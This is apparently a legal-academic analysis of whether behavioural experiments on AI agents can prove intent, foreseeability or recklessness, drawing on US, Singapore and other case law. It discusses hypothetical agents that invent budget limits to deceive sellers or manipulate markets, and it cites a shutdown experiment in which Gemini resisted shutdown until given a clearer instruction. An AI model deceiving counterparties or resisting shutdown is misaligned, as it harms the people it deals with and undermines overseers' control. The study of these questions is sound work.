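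In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Joseph Morissette's conviction for taking spent bomb casings from government land. It held that the jury had to decide what he intended by considering the taking together with his testimony and all the surrounding circumstances. Jurors might doubt his claim that he thought the casings were abandoned, because he knew he was on government land and never asked permission. Or they might believe him because the casings were rusting in heaps, he worked in broad daylight, and he told investigators everything he had done.

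Morissette's use of a truck and a tractor and his trip to market leave no doubt that he meant to take the casings and sell them, and he admitted it. But the crime also required him to know the facts that made the taking wrongful, and his persistence was not evidence that he knew them.

In *Spies v. United States* (1943), also decided by the U.S. Supreme Court, a man had filed no tax return for 1936 and paid no tax. Wilfully failing to do either was a misdemeanour, but prosecutors charged him with the felony of wilfully attempting to evade tax. The Court held that jurors could not infer the attempt from the two failures alone. They needed evidence of some positive act, such as keeping two sets of books, destroying records or hiding assets. According to the prosecution, Spies had insisted on receiving certain income in cash, sent it to his bank by armoured car and deposited it in relatives'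 names. He claimed other motives, and the Court left the jury to choose between the explanations. The U.S. Department of Justice still advises prosecutors to prove conduct meant to mislead the tax authority or conceal something from it.

In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), an 18-year-old had confessed to a killing but denied that he did it purposely or knowingly. The judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend "the ordinary consequences" of their voluntary acts, and the jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because jurors might have thought that they had to find intent once they found a voluntary act, or that the defendant had to disprove intent. Either interpretation would have relieved the prosecution of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors may infer intent from what someone did, but they must remain free to reject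 the inference.

These opinions support part of the parity argument because they let jurors infer a state of mind from conduct, but they give less support to the emphasis on persistence. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette* and *Spies* for the claim that courts distinguish purpose from inadvertence by asking whether a person adjusted to obstacles, but this claim is not on the pages they cite. They also quote *Spies* as allowing an inference "from any conduct", when the opinion refers more narrowly to conduct likely "to mislead or to conceal". They attribute the words "must be inferred" to *Morissette*, but those words are not on the cited page.

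They have other authorities, and few would deny that persistence can be evidence of purpose. But concealment and openness are the most important signs in these two cases. By that standard, the agent in the server experiment looks rather innocent, because it reported the obstacles that stopped it.

### Why the signs work for people

The burglar's conduct is convincing partly because jurors already know that people can want things and make plans. They only have to decide which of a few familiar intentions this person had. In *Morissette*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the requirement of intent no less universal than belief in "freedom of the human will".

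The conduct is also rare without the intention. Suppose that people work around obstacles in 90% of cases where they cause a harm on purpose, and in 10% of cases where they cause it by accident. These numbers, like the others in this section's calculations, are invented. The likelihood ratio in favour of purpose is:

0.90 / 0.10 = 9

A juror who had thought purpose and accident equally likely would now put the probability of purpose at 90%.

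For an AI agent, we would have to compare one that has intentions with one that has none but went through the same training. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and this can produce persistence whether or not it also produces anything we should call an intention. If agents with intentions would work around obstacles 90% of the time and agents without them 85% of the time, the ratio is:

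0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06

Someone who started at 50% would end at about 51%. The starting point also matters. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the agent had intentions would reach only 8%, even if the ratio were 9.

Nobody knows the real figures for AI agents. To measure them, researchers would need one group of agents known to have intentions and another known to have none, and sorting agents into those groups depends on a theory of mental states.

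People also sacrifice more by persisting than an AI agent does. The burglar gave up part of his night and risked prison by coming back, which suggests that he badly wanted to get in. Another attempt may take an agent only a few cents' worth of computing, and it doesn't get tired or frightened, so even a tenth attempt is weak evidence of a strong desire.

A defender of parity could point out that evolution and upbringing made humans persistent, and that this doesn't show human intentions are fake. That's right, and a likelihood ratio near 1 isn't evidence against intentions in AI either. It means that an AI's persistence is little evidence either way.

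A better reply is that Gervais and Nay claim only that agents' behaviour is organised around objectives, not that agents have desires. A court may only want to know whether an agent erased a client's records in pursuit of its task or through a glitch, such as a mistyped file name. Persistence can help answer that question. If agents work around obstacles in 90% of the deletions that serve their task and 10% of those that result from a glitch, the ratio is again 9. The parity argument succeeds for this narrower question. But an agent can erase records in pursuit of a task without representing them as belonging to anybody, just as Morissette could sell the casings without believing that anyone still wanted them.

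Animals are a problem for any stronger version of the argument. A dog that finds its gate latched might dig under the fence and, after its owner lays concrete, learn to climb over. It has persisted and adapted, but no court would find that it trespassed on purpose. Gervais and Nay note that the law generally holds owners and keepers responsible without attributing intent to the animal. They take this as support for their position, because it shows that courts can deal with purposeful behaviour without treating the animal as a person. But it also shows that persistence and adaptation have never been enough for legal intent. They add that AI systems differ from animals because people design them, but this is a reason to hold the designers responsible rather than to find intent in the system.

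Courts may even read too much into human conduct. Soh's *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* discusses the "fundamental attribution error", the mistake of explaining behaviour by a person's character while overlooking the situation. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 65% of volunteers kept giving a protesting stranger what seemed to be electric shocks, up to 450 volts. Some psychologists attribute this to the experimenter's authority and the gradual increase in the shocks, though critics say the results have been misrepresented and misinterpreted. If these psychologists are right, treating people and AI systems equally might mean being more cautious about inferring intent from human conduct, rather than less cautious about inferring it from an AI's.

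Soh argues that AI systems are "situational characters", whose behaviour depends more on outside forces than on anything internal, because people write and rewrite the systems' decision processes. That reason fits language models poorly, since developers train them instead of writing their decision rules. But their behaviour does depend heavily on the situation. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, a clearer instruction made Gemini comply in every run.

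### When courts impute intent

Gervais and Nay also avoid the problem of proof by replying that courts often assign intent by legal rule, so an agent might not need to have intent of its own. This table gives four such rules, with a simple example of each.

| Rule | What people actually did or thought | What the rule adds | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate criminal liability | An employee committed fraud while doing the company's business | The company intended the fraud | Powerful organisations should be accountable |
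| Collective knowledge | One employee knew of a payment, and another knew that such payments must be reported | The company knew both facts | A company should not escape liability because its knowledge was divided |
| Transferred intent | A man shot at his rival and killed a bystander | He intended to kill the bystander | He is no less to blame because he missed |
| Objective assent | A man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said it was a joke | He agreed to sell | Buyers need to be able to rely on what sellers say and do |

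The last example comes from *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. The court held the seller to what his words and conduct would reasonably have conveyed, whatever he privately intended.

A jury that infers intent can get a fact wrong. If Morissette really thought the casings were abandoned, a jury that found otherwise would have been mistaken about him. An imputation can't be mistaken in that way. The rule would bind the seller of the farm even if he proved beyond doubt that he had been joking. He could only argue that the rule was unfair or had bad effects, so anyone who defends it needs a policy reason.

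No experiment can supply a reason for making firms pay for the harm their AI agents cause. Suppose researchers established that a buyer agent invents a budget limit in 60% of its negotiations. We would still have to decide whether the seller who believed the claim or the firm that deployed the agent should bear the loss. This depends on fairness, incentives and who can prevent the loss most cheaply. The 60% figure is useful to someone who already thinks that firms should pay for harms they could have discovered by testing, but it isn't a reason to think so.

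Imputation doesn't require persistence either. American statutes allow software to form a contract even when no person reviews the transaction, and according to Gervais and Nay, the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent. A reordering script that stops at the first error can therefore bind its owner just as an agent that keeps retrying can. Gervais and Nay could answer that persistence matters because it widens the gap between what a person asked for and what the agent did, and courts need rules for that gap. This is a fair explanation of why the question of responsibility comes up, but a court would still need a reason to answer it one way or the other.

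Many of the familiar rules also start from a guilty state of mind that some human had. The man who killed the bystander, for example, did mean to kill somebody. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that even corporate criminal liability presupposes a culpable person whose intent a court can impute to the company. When an AI agent causes a harm that no human intended, there may be no guilty state of mind to impute. The closest precedent is collective knowledge, because no single employee has to know everything that the company counts as knowing.

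Rules of this kind can also vary with how much the principal authorised. Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law dealt with slaves, who were not legal persons but often ran businesses with a fund their master entrusted to them. The master was liable for the whole of any transaction he had ordered, but only up to the value of the fund if the slave had simply been managing it. Creditors did not have to prove what the slave had intended.

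Criminal courts have much less freedom to impute intent. *Sandstrom* bars them from presuming it where it is an element of the crime, so a court could not attribute an intent to an AI agent and then treat that as proof of its human operator's intent. Lawmakers can allow convictions without proof of intent by leaving it out of the offence. The opinion in *Morissette* traces this practice in the United States to an 1849 Connecticut case, which held that a tavernkeeper could be convicted of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard even if he didn't know the man was one. Similar offences followed for adulterated milk and other dangers to the public.

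The U.S. Supreme Court explained these offences by policy. The accused can usually prevent the violation with reasonable care, the penalties tend to be small, and the harm is the same whatever the accused intended. In an 1846 case about adulterated tobacco, an English judge gave a blunter reason, which was that officers would very seldom be able to prove knowledge. Regulators face a similar difficulty with opaque AI systems, and dropping the intent requirement seems more honest than pretending that a test has proved intent.

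### Competing theories of AI and intent

Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- autonomy and initiative, meaning how far the system chooses its own means
- goal persistence
- inducement of reliance, for instance by simulating empathy or authority
- opacity, meaning that nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did
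- deployment context, with a lower threshold in areas such as healthcare or where the users are children

Only autonomy and persistence closely resemble the evidence from which a jury infers purpose. Opacity can't make it more likely that a system intended something, and a chatbot doesn't become more purposeful when a company moves it from a game to a hospital. These factors make sense as policy reasons, since a company that controls a system nobody can explain is often better placed to bear the risk than the system's victims. Gervais and Nay accept that the factors don't establish intent as a fact about the system, and that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. They also reject giving machines mens rea, because a machine can't be punished or shamed in any meaningful sense. But they don't say how much weight each factor should have, so two courts could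 apply the list to the same agent and reach opposite results.

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. They argue that if liability depended on intent, people could escape it by using AI, so courts should hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use these programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, which requires no fault.

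Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", roughly that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This protects people's freedom to take part in public debate, which fear of lawsuits could otherwise discourage. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no such freedom to protect, so courts should treat a false statement from a chatbot more like a defect in a product. This is persuasive about the program itself, but strict rules could still lead its developer to block legitimate answers about public figures. They also mention rules that presume actors intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Such a rule might work in a civil case, but in a criminal one it would closely resemble the instruction the Supreme Court rejected in *Sandstrom*.

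Their approach hardly depends on whether AI has intentions. Even if someone proved that a model had them, courts could still ask whether the company that deployed it had taken reasonable care.

Mukherjee and Chang agree that an AI system can't have mens rea, but they think courts can use its behaviour to trace human fault. They propose using a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as one for foresight, and its safety features as one for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of who influenced what and divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

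They want to prevent blame from falling on whoever is closest to the harm. After a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But with a graph of this kind, a court would also have to examine the choices of the people who built and ran the test.

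Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI then sends out other AI agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Its behaviour is strongly goal-directed, but that is a poor proxy for intent because it gives little evidence of whether the user wanted the copying or the developer expected it. The court would learn more from the prompt, the training rewards and the warnings that the user and the developer had each received.

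Other writers reject the language of machine intent altogether. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) argue that language models produce legal texts without any intention. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted a law that ChatGPT had drafted from a 49-word prompt. Rabanos and Spaić conclude that a text can be law, and courts can interpret it, without any intention behind its creation.

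In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle raise a different objection, that agency is a status people give to something in a social setting, not a quantity that a model can have more or less of. They warn that companies may benefit from calling their models agents, because the public might then blame the models. Gervais and Nay fear the same result from the opposite wording. They argue that if courts treat an AI's conduct as legally meaningless, everyone involved can point to the machine's autonomy as an excuse. Both worries are reasonable, and a rule that names who must pay would address them better than either choice of words.

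### One test result in court

Suppose a firm's buyer agent tells a seller that its budget is $50,000, although the firm has set no limit. The seller gives a discount, learns the truth and sues. Tests then show that the same agent invents a limit in 60% of negotiations where this could lower the price, but in only 5% of those where the price is already fixed. None of the writers discusses this case, so the table shows how their general positions would apply to it.

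| Theory | What a court would do with the test result |
|---|---|
| Parity argument alone | Treat it as evidence that the agent was trying to lower the price, and perhaps that it meant to mislead |
| Gervais and Nay's five factors | Count it towards autonomy, consider the other factors, and decide whether to treat the claim as intentional for this type of lawsuit |
| Ayres and Balkin | Ask whether the firm and the developer took reasonable steps against a risk that they could have measured |
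| Mukherjee and Chang | Treat the difference between 60% and 5% as a proxy for intent, then trace it to choices about training, instructions and safeguards |
| Rabanos and Spaić | Make no finding of intent, and interpret the message by what it conveyed |
| Timaite and Castelle | Ask who presented the software as an agent and who should answer for that decision |

The difference between 60% and 5% is better evidence than persistence alone because it shows that the false claim depends on whether there is a discount to gain. But it doesn't show that the agent represented the claim as false, so a court relying on parity alone would need a further step to find an intent to deceive.

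The choice of theory matters most if the firm had tested the agent carefully, told it not to invent limits and checked a sample of its messages. A court using the five factors could still treat the false claim as intentional and hold the firm liable. Under a standard of reasonable care, the seller might recover nothing. Under strict liability, which Ayres and Balkin also allow for, the firm would have to pay despite its care, and the seller would not need to prove anything about the agent's intent.

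## Which legal conclusions can behavioural experiments support?

A test result that decides one lawsuit may be irrelevant to another, because different legal questions depend on different facts, and often on different people's states of mind. A court might have to decide whether a firm must honour a contract that its AI agent made, whether the firm should have foreseen a harm, or whether one of its employees committed fraud. We therefore take each area of law separately. The rules below are American unless stated otherwise, and vary somewhat between states.

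### Contracts that nobody reviewed

A behavioural test adds little to most contract disputes, which depend on how each side's words and conduct would reasonably be understood. The messages between the parties already show what they appeared to agree to.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two software programs ("electronic agents") can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. According to Gervais and Nay, attribution depends on whether the firm authorised the software and whether the software stayed within that authority. They add that unpredictability has never been a complete defence, since human agents also surprise the people they work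 for.

If a firm tells an AI agent to buy software licences and the agent agrees to an unusual renewal term, the term may bind the firm even though nobody there thought of it. Tests showing that such agents often write new terms would only make it harder for the firm to claim it could not have expected this. If the agent bought a lorry instead, a court would look at the firm's instructions and at what the firm had told the seller, and behavioural tests would not help establish either.

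### Whose knowledge counted in *Quoine v B2C2*

States of mind matter more when one side says a contract rests on a mistake. In 2017, the trading firm B2C2 was using software to sell ether for bitcoin on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, and the exchange ran short of orders. Its software then closed out some customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's offer of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the customers' mistake about the price made the trades invalid.

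In Singapore, one side's mistake about a basic term can undo a contract if the other side knew about the mistake, or if it should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until after they happened, so the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

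The programmer, Mr Boonen, had included the extreme price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and he had not considered how the exchange treated customers who traded with borrowed money. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

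The majority's approach relied on the software being deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer had in effect chosen every response in advance. Nobody chooses a language model's responses this way, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract without human involvement. The model developer's engineers know nothing about the deal, and the employee who wrote the prompt may not know what the model will do with it.

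The Singapore Court of Appeal also counted what the person running the software learned after it was written, up to when the contract was made. Otherwise, someone could discover that a program was exploiting other people's mistakes and deliberately leave it running without that knowledge counting. By the same reasoning, a deployer that reads a test report on a language-model agent before a contract is made could gain the relevant knowledge, although the court did not decide this.

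Tests could also be evidence against the other party. Suppose a seller experiments with a buyer's agent, finds that it accepts any price after a certain phrase, and then uses the phrase. The seller's records of those experiments would come much closer to proving the knowledge that Boonen lacked.

It also matters when someone knew of a mistake. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine argued that this proved he knew there had been a mistake. The court said the email showed, at most, what he thought after the trades.

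### False statements by an agent

A principal is generally liable for misrepresentations that an agent makes within its actual or apparent authority. Both kinds of authority depend on what the principal communicated. Actual authority covers what the agent could reasonably take the principal's instructions to allow, and apparent authority covers what the principal led outsiders to believe the agent was allowed to do.

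Gervais and Nay apply these rules to AI. A firm that presents a chatbot as its purchasing representative can't easily disown a deal by arguing that the AI went too far. A broad instruction, such as to negotiate the best available terms, also exposes the firm to more risk than an instruction to offer a fixed price.

Tests can help show that a false statement fell within this kind of mandate. If an agent regularly invents budget limits while doing what its user asked, an invented limit looks like part of the job rather than a malfunction. But tests of the agent can't show that a particular seller believed the claim or reasonably relied on it.

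Applying agency law to software raises another difficulty, which Gervais and Nay discuss only briefly. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is a tool and can't legally be an agent. When an employee lies to a customer, the employee intends to deceive, and the employer is liable. With software, a claimant who alleges fraud must either persuade a court to impute an intent to deceive or find someone at the firm who knew enough to have one. The claimant could instead allege negligent misrepresentation, which requires only a lack of reasonable care about whether the statement was true.

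### Foreseeable harm and safer designs

Behavioural tests are most useful in negligence and product liability, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm. In negligence, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. In a claim about defective design, it often asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

An experiment with a control condition can answer much of the second question. In Google DeepMind's shutdown comparison, for example, a clearer prompt made Gemini comply every time. A claimant could use this result to argue that a safer design was available and cost almost nothing.

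*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the best-known American case on harm from a chatbot's design. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mainly ones imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. The companies she sued asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would support a legal claim.

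The judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed to use human mannerisms such as "Uhm". She also held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control, which was enough for a duty of care. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

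Given this distinction between design and ideas, researchers could usefully run the same distressed conversation with and without age checks or a crisis warning and measure how often the chatbot encouraged the user to seek help. Counting disturbing messages would be weaker evidence that a particular design feature was responsible.

The ruling also shows how research can become evidence of what a company knew. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just ignoring warning signs. She alleged that Google's internal reports had described dangers in the language model LaMDA, and that Character.AI was built on LaMDA. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could support a plausible inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. At trial, Garcia would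 have needed evidence that the two systems were similar enough for reports about LaMDA to reveal the defects in Character.AI.

That trial did not take place. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes an agreement "in principle" that covered several similar lawsuits.

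Gervais and Nay call *Garcia* a proof of concept, though they warn against reading too much into it. They overstate the ruling when they say the judge found that the app's design foreseeably made children emotionally dependent, because she only assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope. The ruling is still a useful example of how a legal claim about an AI's behaviour can proceed without alleging anything about its mind.

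### What the deployer knew

Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires that the defendant was actually aware of the risk. Test results can be evidence of that awareness, and Gervais and Nay think this is one of the main legal uses of their experiments. They argue that as evidence about persistent and deceptive agents accumulates, deployers will find it harder to claim they did not know of the risk.

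This is right about tests in general, but their own experiments provide little evidence about any particular deployer. A published paper about an unnamed model might support a negligence claim by showing that a careful firm should have looked into the risk. To prove recklessness, a claimant or prosecutor needs evidence that someone at the firm knew of the risk. An email sending a manager a report on the firm's own agent would be better evidence of this than the paper, and evidence that the manager discussed the report at a meeting would be stronger than the email alone.

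Awareness also isn't enough if the risk was justified. A hospital might knowingly deploy an agent that makes a serious scheduling error once in 10,000 bookings because its human staff make the same error five times as often. A test can measure both rates, but the court still has to decide whether the benefit was worth the risk.

People sometimes avoid learning something so that they can later deny having known it. The law calls this wilful blindness and often treats it as knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The U.S. Supreme Court set out a similar rule in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, which requires that the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

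In that case, a company bought a rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The company then asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't mention that it had copied the design. The Court held that this was enough for a jury to find wilful blindness.

Gervais and Nay argue that a firm's failure to stress-test an agent before using it in a high-risk setting may likewise support an inference of awareness. That inference would be fair if the firm had strong suspicions and cancelled a test to avoid confirming them. A firm that never thought about the risk doesn't meet the standard in *Global-Tech*, however careless it was.

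### Crimes that require purpose

Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to trade profitably, and the agent works out for itself how to manipulate the market. Prosecutors run 1,000 simulations and find that the agent manipulates prices whenever this would be profitable and never otherwise. The simulations are good evidence that the manipulation served the agent's task. But if the crime requires a person to have intended the manipulation, the simulations can't establish that intent, because they contain no information about what anyone at the bank wanted.

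How people use test results can be evidence of what they intended. An engineer might try 50 prompts, find the one that makes the agent manipulate prices most often, and deploy the agent with that prompt. The choice would be strong evidence of the engineer's purpose. The law has also long held people responsible for crimes they commit through someone who lacks a guilty mind, such as a child sent to steal a purse. Gervais and Nay accept that this rule might apply to a person who uses a simple AI system to commit a crime.

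If nobody instructed, selected or welcomed the behaviour, there may be no one to convict. Philosophers and lawyers call this the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harms from learning machines when the makers and operators could not predict the machines' behaviour. Mukherjee and Chang think the gap becomes much worse when several AI agents act together. In their example, a user's request for a market report leads to mass copying. The request is too general to count as an act of copying. The user also doesn't know about the copying and can't supervise it, which undermines the usual grounds for holding one person liable for another's infringement. The developer can reply that its system has many lawful uses.

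How serious the gap is depends on the kind of liability. Criminal law has never treated every harm as an intentional crime. Someone who kills by accident isn't a murderer, and failing to convict a person who had no bad intention may be the right result. The gap is more worrying if victims also go without compensation, or if firms can profit from harmful behaviour they avoid investigating.

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies responsible for what their systems do. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

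Gervais and Nay suggest that lawmakers could partly fill the gap in criminal law with endangerment offences, which punish people for creating an unjustifiable risk even if no harm follows. Test results would be central to such cases, because prosecutors would have to prove how large the risk was and that the defendant knew about it. Gervais and Nay warn that an offence defined too broadly could discourage useful innovation.

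This table sets out what a well-run test of an agent could prove in each area.

| Type of claim | Whose state of mind counts | Warranted inference | Unwarranted inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Usually nobody's private thoughts; for mistake, what the other side knew | The deployer could expect its agent to write new terms | The agent itself consented to the deal |
| Misstatement by an agent | The principal's, for fraud, unless the court imputes an intent | False claims are a regular part of how the agent does this task | The counterparty reasonably relied on the claim |
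| Negligence | A reasonable firm's | The risk was foreseeable, and a precaution would have reduced it | The firm actually knew about the risk |
| Defective design | Often nobody's | A safer design was available | The design caused this particular harm, without evidence about the incident |
| Recklessness | The defendant's | A defendant who read the result was aware of the risk | Everyone who used a similar agent was aware of it |
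| Wilful blindness | The defendant's | A defendant who suspected the result and cancelled the test avoided learning it | Every firm that did not test was wilfully blind |
| Crime requiring purpose | The human or corporate defendant's | The behaviour served the agent's task | The defendant wanted the behaviour |

### A lawsuit over an invented budget

Suppose a vendor sells a buyer agent with a test report. In 200 simulated negotiations where the user had set no budget, the agent invented a limit in 48 (24%). In another 200, the vendor added an instruction never to state a limit the user hadn't set, and the agent invented one in 6 (3%).

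A manager at a firm reads the report and deploys the agent without the instruction. The agent tells a seller who has asked for $60,000 that it can't pay more than $50,000, and she accepts that amount. She later learns that there was no limit and sues the firm for the difference.

The report helps the seller prove what the manager knew and what the firm could have done. The seller doesn't need it to prove that the statement was false, because the message log records what the agent said and the firm's files show that the firm had set no limit.

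The firm can't escape the contract by saying that no person approved it. The seller would also struggle to undo it for mistake, at least under the rule in *Quoine*, because she was right about the price and the product and wrong only about the buyer's circumstances. The Singapore Court of Appeal took this distinction from an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The seller in that case could stay silent about the buyer's error, but a judge made an exception for deceit. Our seller should therefore base her claim on the false statement.

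She can argue that the agent made the statement while doing what the firm had asked it to do. But she must also show that the statement was material and that she was reasonable to believe it, and no test of the agent can decide either question. Negotiators often exaggerate their limits, and under the American Bar Association's ethics rules, lawyers' claims about what settlement a client would accept are ordinarily not statements of material fact. A court might say that she should have expected some bluffing. Her case would be stronger if the agent had described a specific budget approved by the firm's board.

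The report is most helpful on care and causation. It proves that the firm knew about the risk and had a cheap way to reduce it. We can also estimate how many of the invented limits the instruction would have prevented:

(0.24 − 0.03) / 0.24 = 0.875

If this negotiation resembled the simulated ones, there is at least an 87.5% chance that the instruction would have prevented the false claim. Civil courts generally require only that something is more likely than not. But many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and product liability has a similar limit, so the seller would probably have to sue for negligent misrepresentation.

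To prove fraud, she would have to show that the firm knew the claim was false, or knew that it had no proper basis for making it. The manager knew nothing about this particular negotiation. But if the firm planned 20 negotiations like those in the test, the probability of at least one invented limit was:

1 − 0.76²⁰ ≈ 0.996

So the manager could be practically certain that the agent would make a false claim to somebody, but American tort law limits when such certainty counts as intent. For physical injuries, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends finding intent from near-certainty only when the defendant knew that a particular person, or someone in a small group in one place, would be harmed. Otherwise, a carmaker that knows some of its cars will crash would count as intentionally injuring the drivers. By analogy, the 24% rate is better evidence that the manager was reckless than that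 she intentionally deceived whoever received the false claim.

A criminal conviction for fraud would require proof of intent to defraud. The report and the decision to deploy would probably not be enough. If the manager had also written to a colleague, "Leave the instruction out, the bluffing saves us money," that message would be strong evidence of her intent. The report would show that she understood what the agent would do. Prosecutors could make this case without asking whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

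### When a court should rely on a test

The seller might use a test report in a lawsuit to prove how the agent behaves, in which case the test has to be reliable. Or she might use it to prove that somebody had warned the manager. It then matters much less whether the figures were exactly right, because a report with some errors can still give notice of a possible problem.

For the first use, the seller would normally call an expert, and in US federal courts the expert must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

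- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The fourth requirement is likely to be hard to meet with a test of a different system. The expert should use the same version of the model, with the same tools, prompts and settings, or explain why the differences don't matter. This can be difficult because vendors update models and deployers rewrite prompts. The shutdown experiments showed that a small change to the prompt can greatly change the result, so someone who tests the model with the vendor's default prompt can't assume that the rate will be the same with the firm's own prompt.

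The setting also has to resemble the real one, because rates can differ a lot between settings, as they did in Liu and colleagues' web tests. For our seller, the expert should use negotiations over similar products, with counterparties who respond as real sellers do.

Sufficient data means enough trials to give a useful estimate. The approximate 95% range for the vendor's result is:

0.24 ± 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 200) ≈ 0.24 ± 0.06

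The true rate is therefore probably between 18% and 30%. If the vendor had run only 25 negotiations and found 6 invented limits, the estimate would still be 24%, but the range would be about 7% to 41%. An expert should report the range and explain how someone decided what counted as an invented limit, since language models that score such behaviour often disagree. Having people check a sample of the scores would be wise, because federal judges consider a method's known error rate when they assess its reliability.

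Controls help to meet the requirement of reliable methods. An expert who says that the missing instruction caused the false claims should have run the agent with and without that instruction, changing nothing else. An expert who says only that the agent invents limits in about a quarter of negotiations doesn't need that comparison.

How much the timing of a test matters depends on its purpose. To prove what the manager knew, the seller needs a report that reached her before the negotiation. To prove how the agent behaves, an expert can run new tests after the lawsuit begins if the old version is still available. Deployers therefore have good reason to keep copies of their prompts and records of which model they used. Gervais and Nay propose that regulators require such records, and that courts draw conclusions against defendants who control a system but can't reconstruct what it did.

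Gervais and Nay's own negotiation experiment would be hard to use as expert evidence about a particular agent, because it lacks a named model, a rate and a control condition. A judge could reasonably exclude an opinion that relied on it to estimate how a firm's agent behaves. The experiment would be more useful as evidence that the risk was publicly known after May 2026.

### Would firms stop testing?

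If a test report can make a firm liable, its lawyers may advise it not to test. The manager in our example would have been harder to sue for recklessness if she had never seen the vendor's figures. A rule that punishes firms for what they learn could reduce what everyone knows about dangerous agents. American evidence law already addresses a related problem. The other side generally can't use a company's repairs after an accident to prove negligence, partly because lawmakers don't want to discourage repairs. That protection doesn't cover a test the company ran before the accident and ignored.

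Gervais and Nay answer with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a firm that refuses to look may count as knowing what it would have found. This works against a firm that suspects a problem and deliberately avoids confirming it, but does little about firms that never suspect anything. A firm that wants to stay ignorant also has good reason not to write its suspicions down.

Negligence law is better suited to these firms. The seller could argue that the firm was careless not to test its negotiating agent before letting it speak to suppliers, because any reasonable firm would have done so. A firm that tests an agent and fixes what it finds has better evidence that it took reasonable care. Someone in the manager's position faces the most risk if she reads the report and does nothing, which gives her a reason to add the instruction.

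The deterrent may still be strong where the main threat is punishment for recklessness, because ignorance can protect a defendant in those cases. Lawmakers could respond by requiring tests before firms use agents in high-risk settings. A firm that skipped a required test would then break the law whether or not it suspected a problem.

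## What did investigations in 2026 establish about what AI systems knew and intended?

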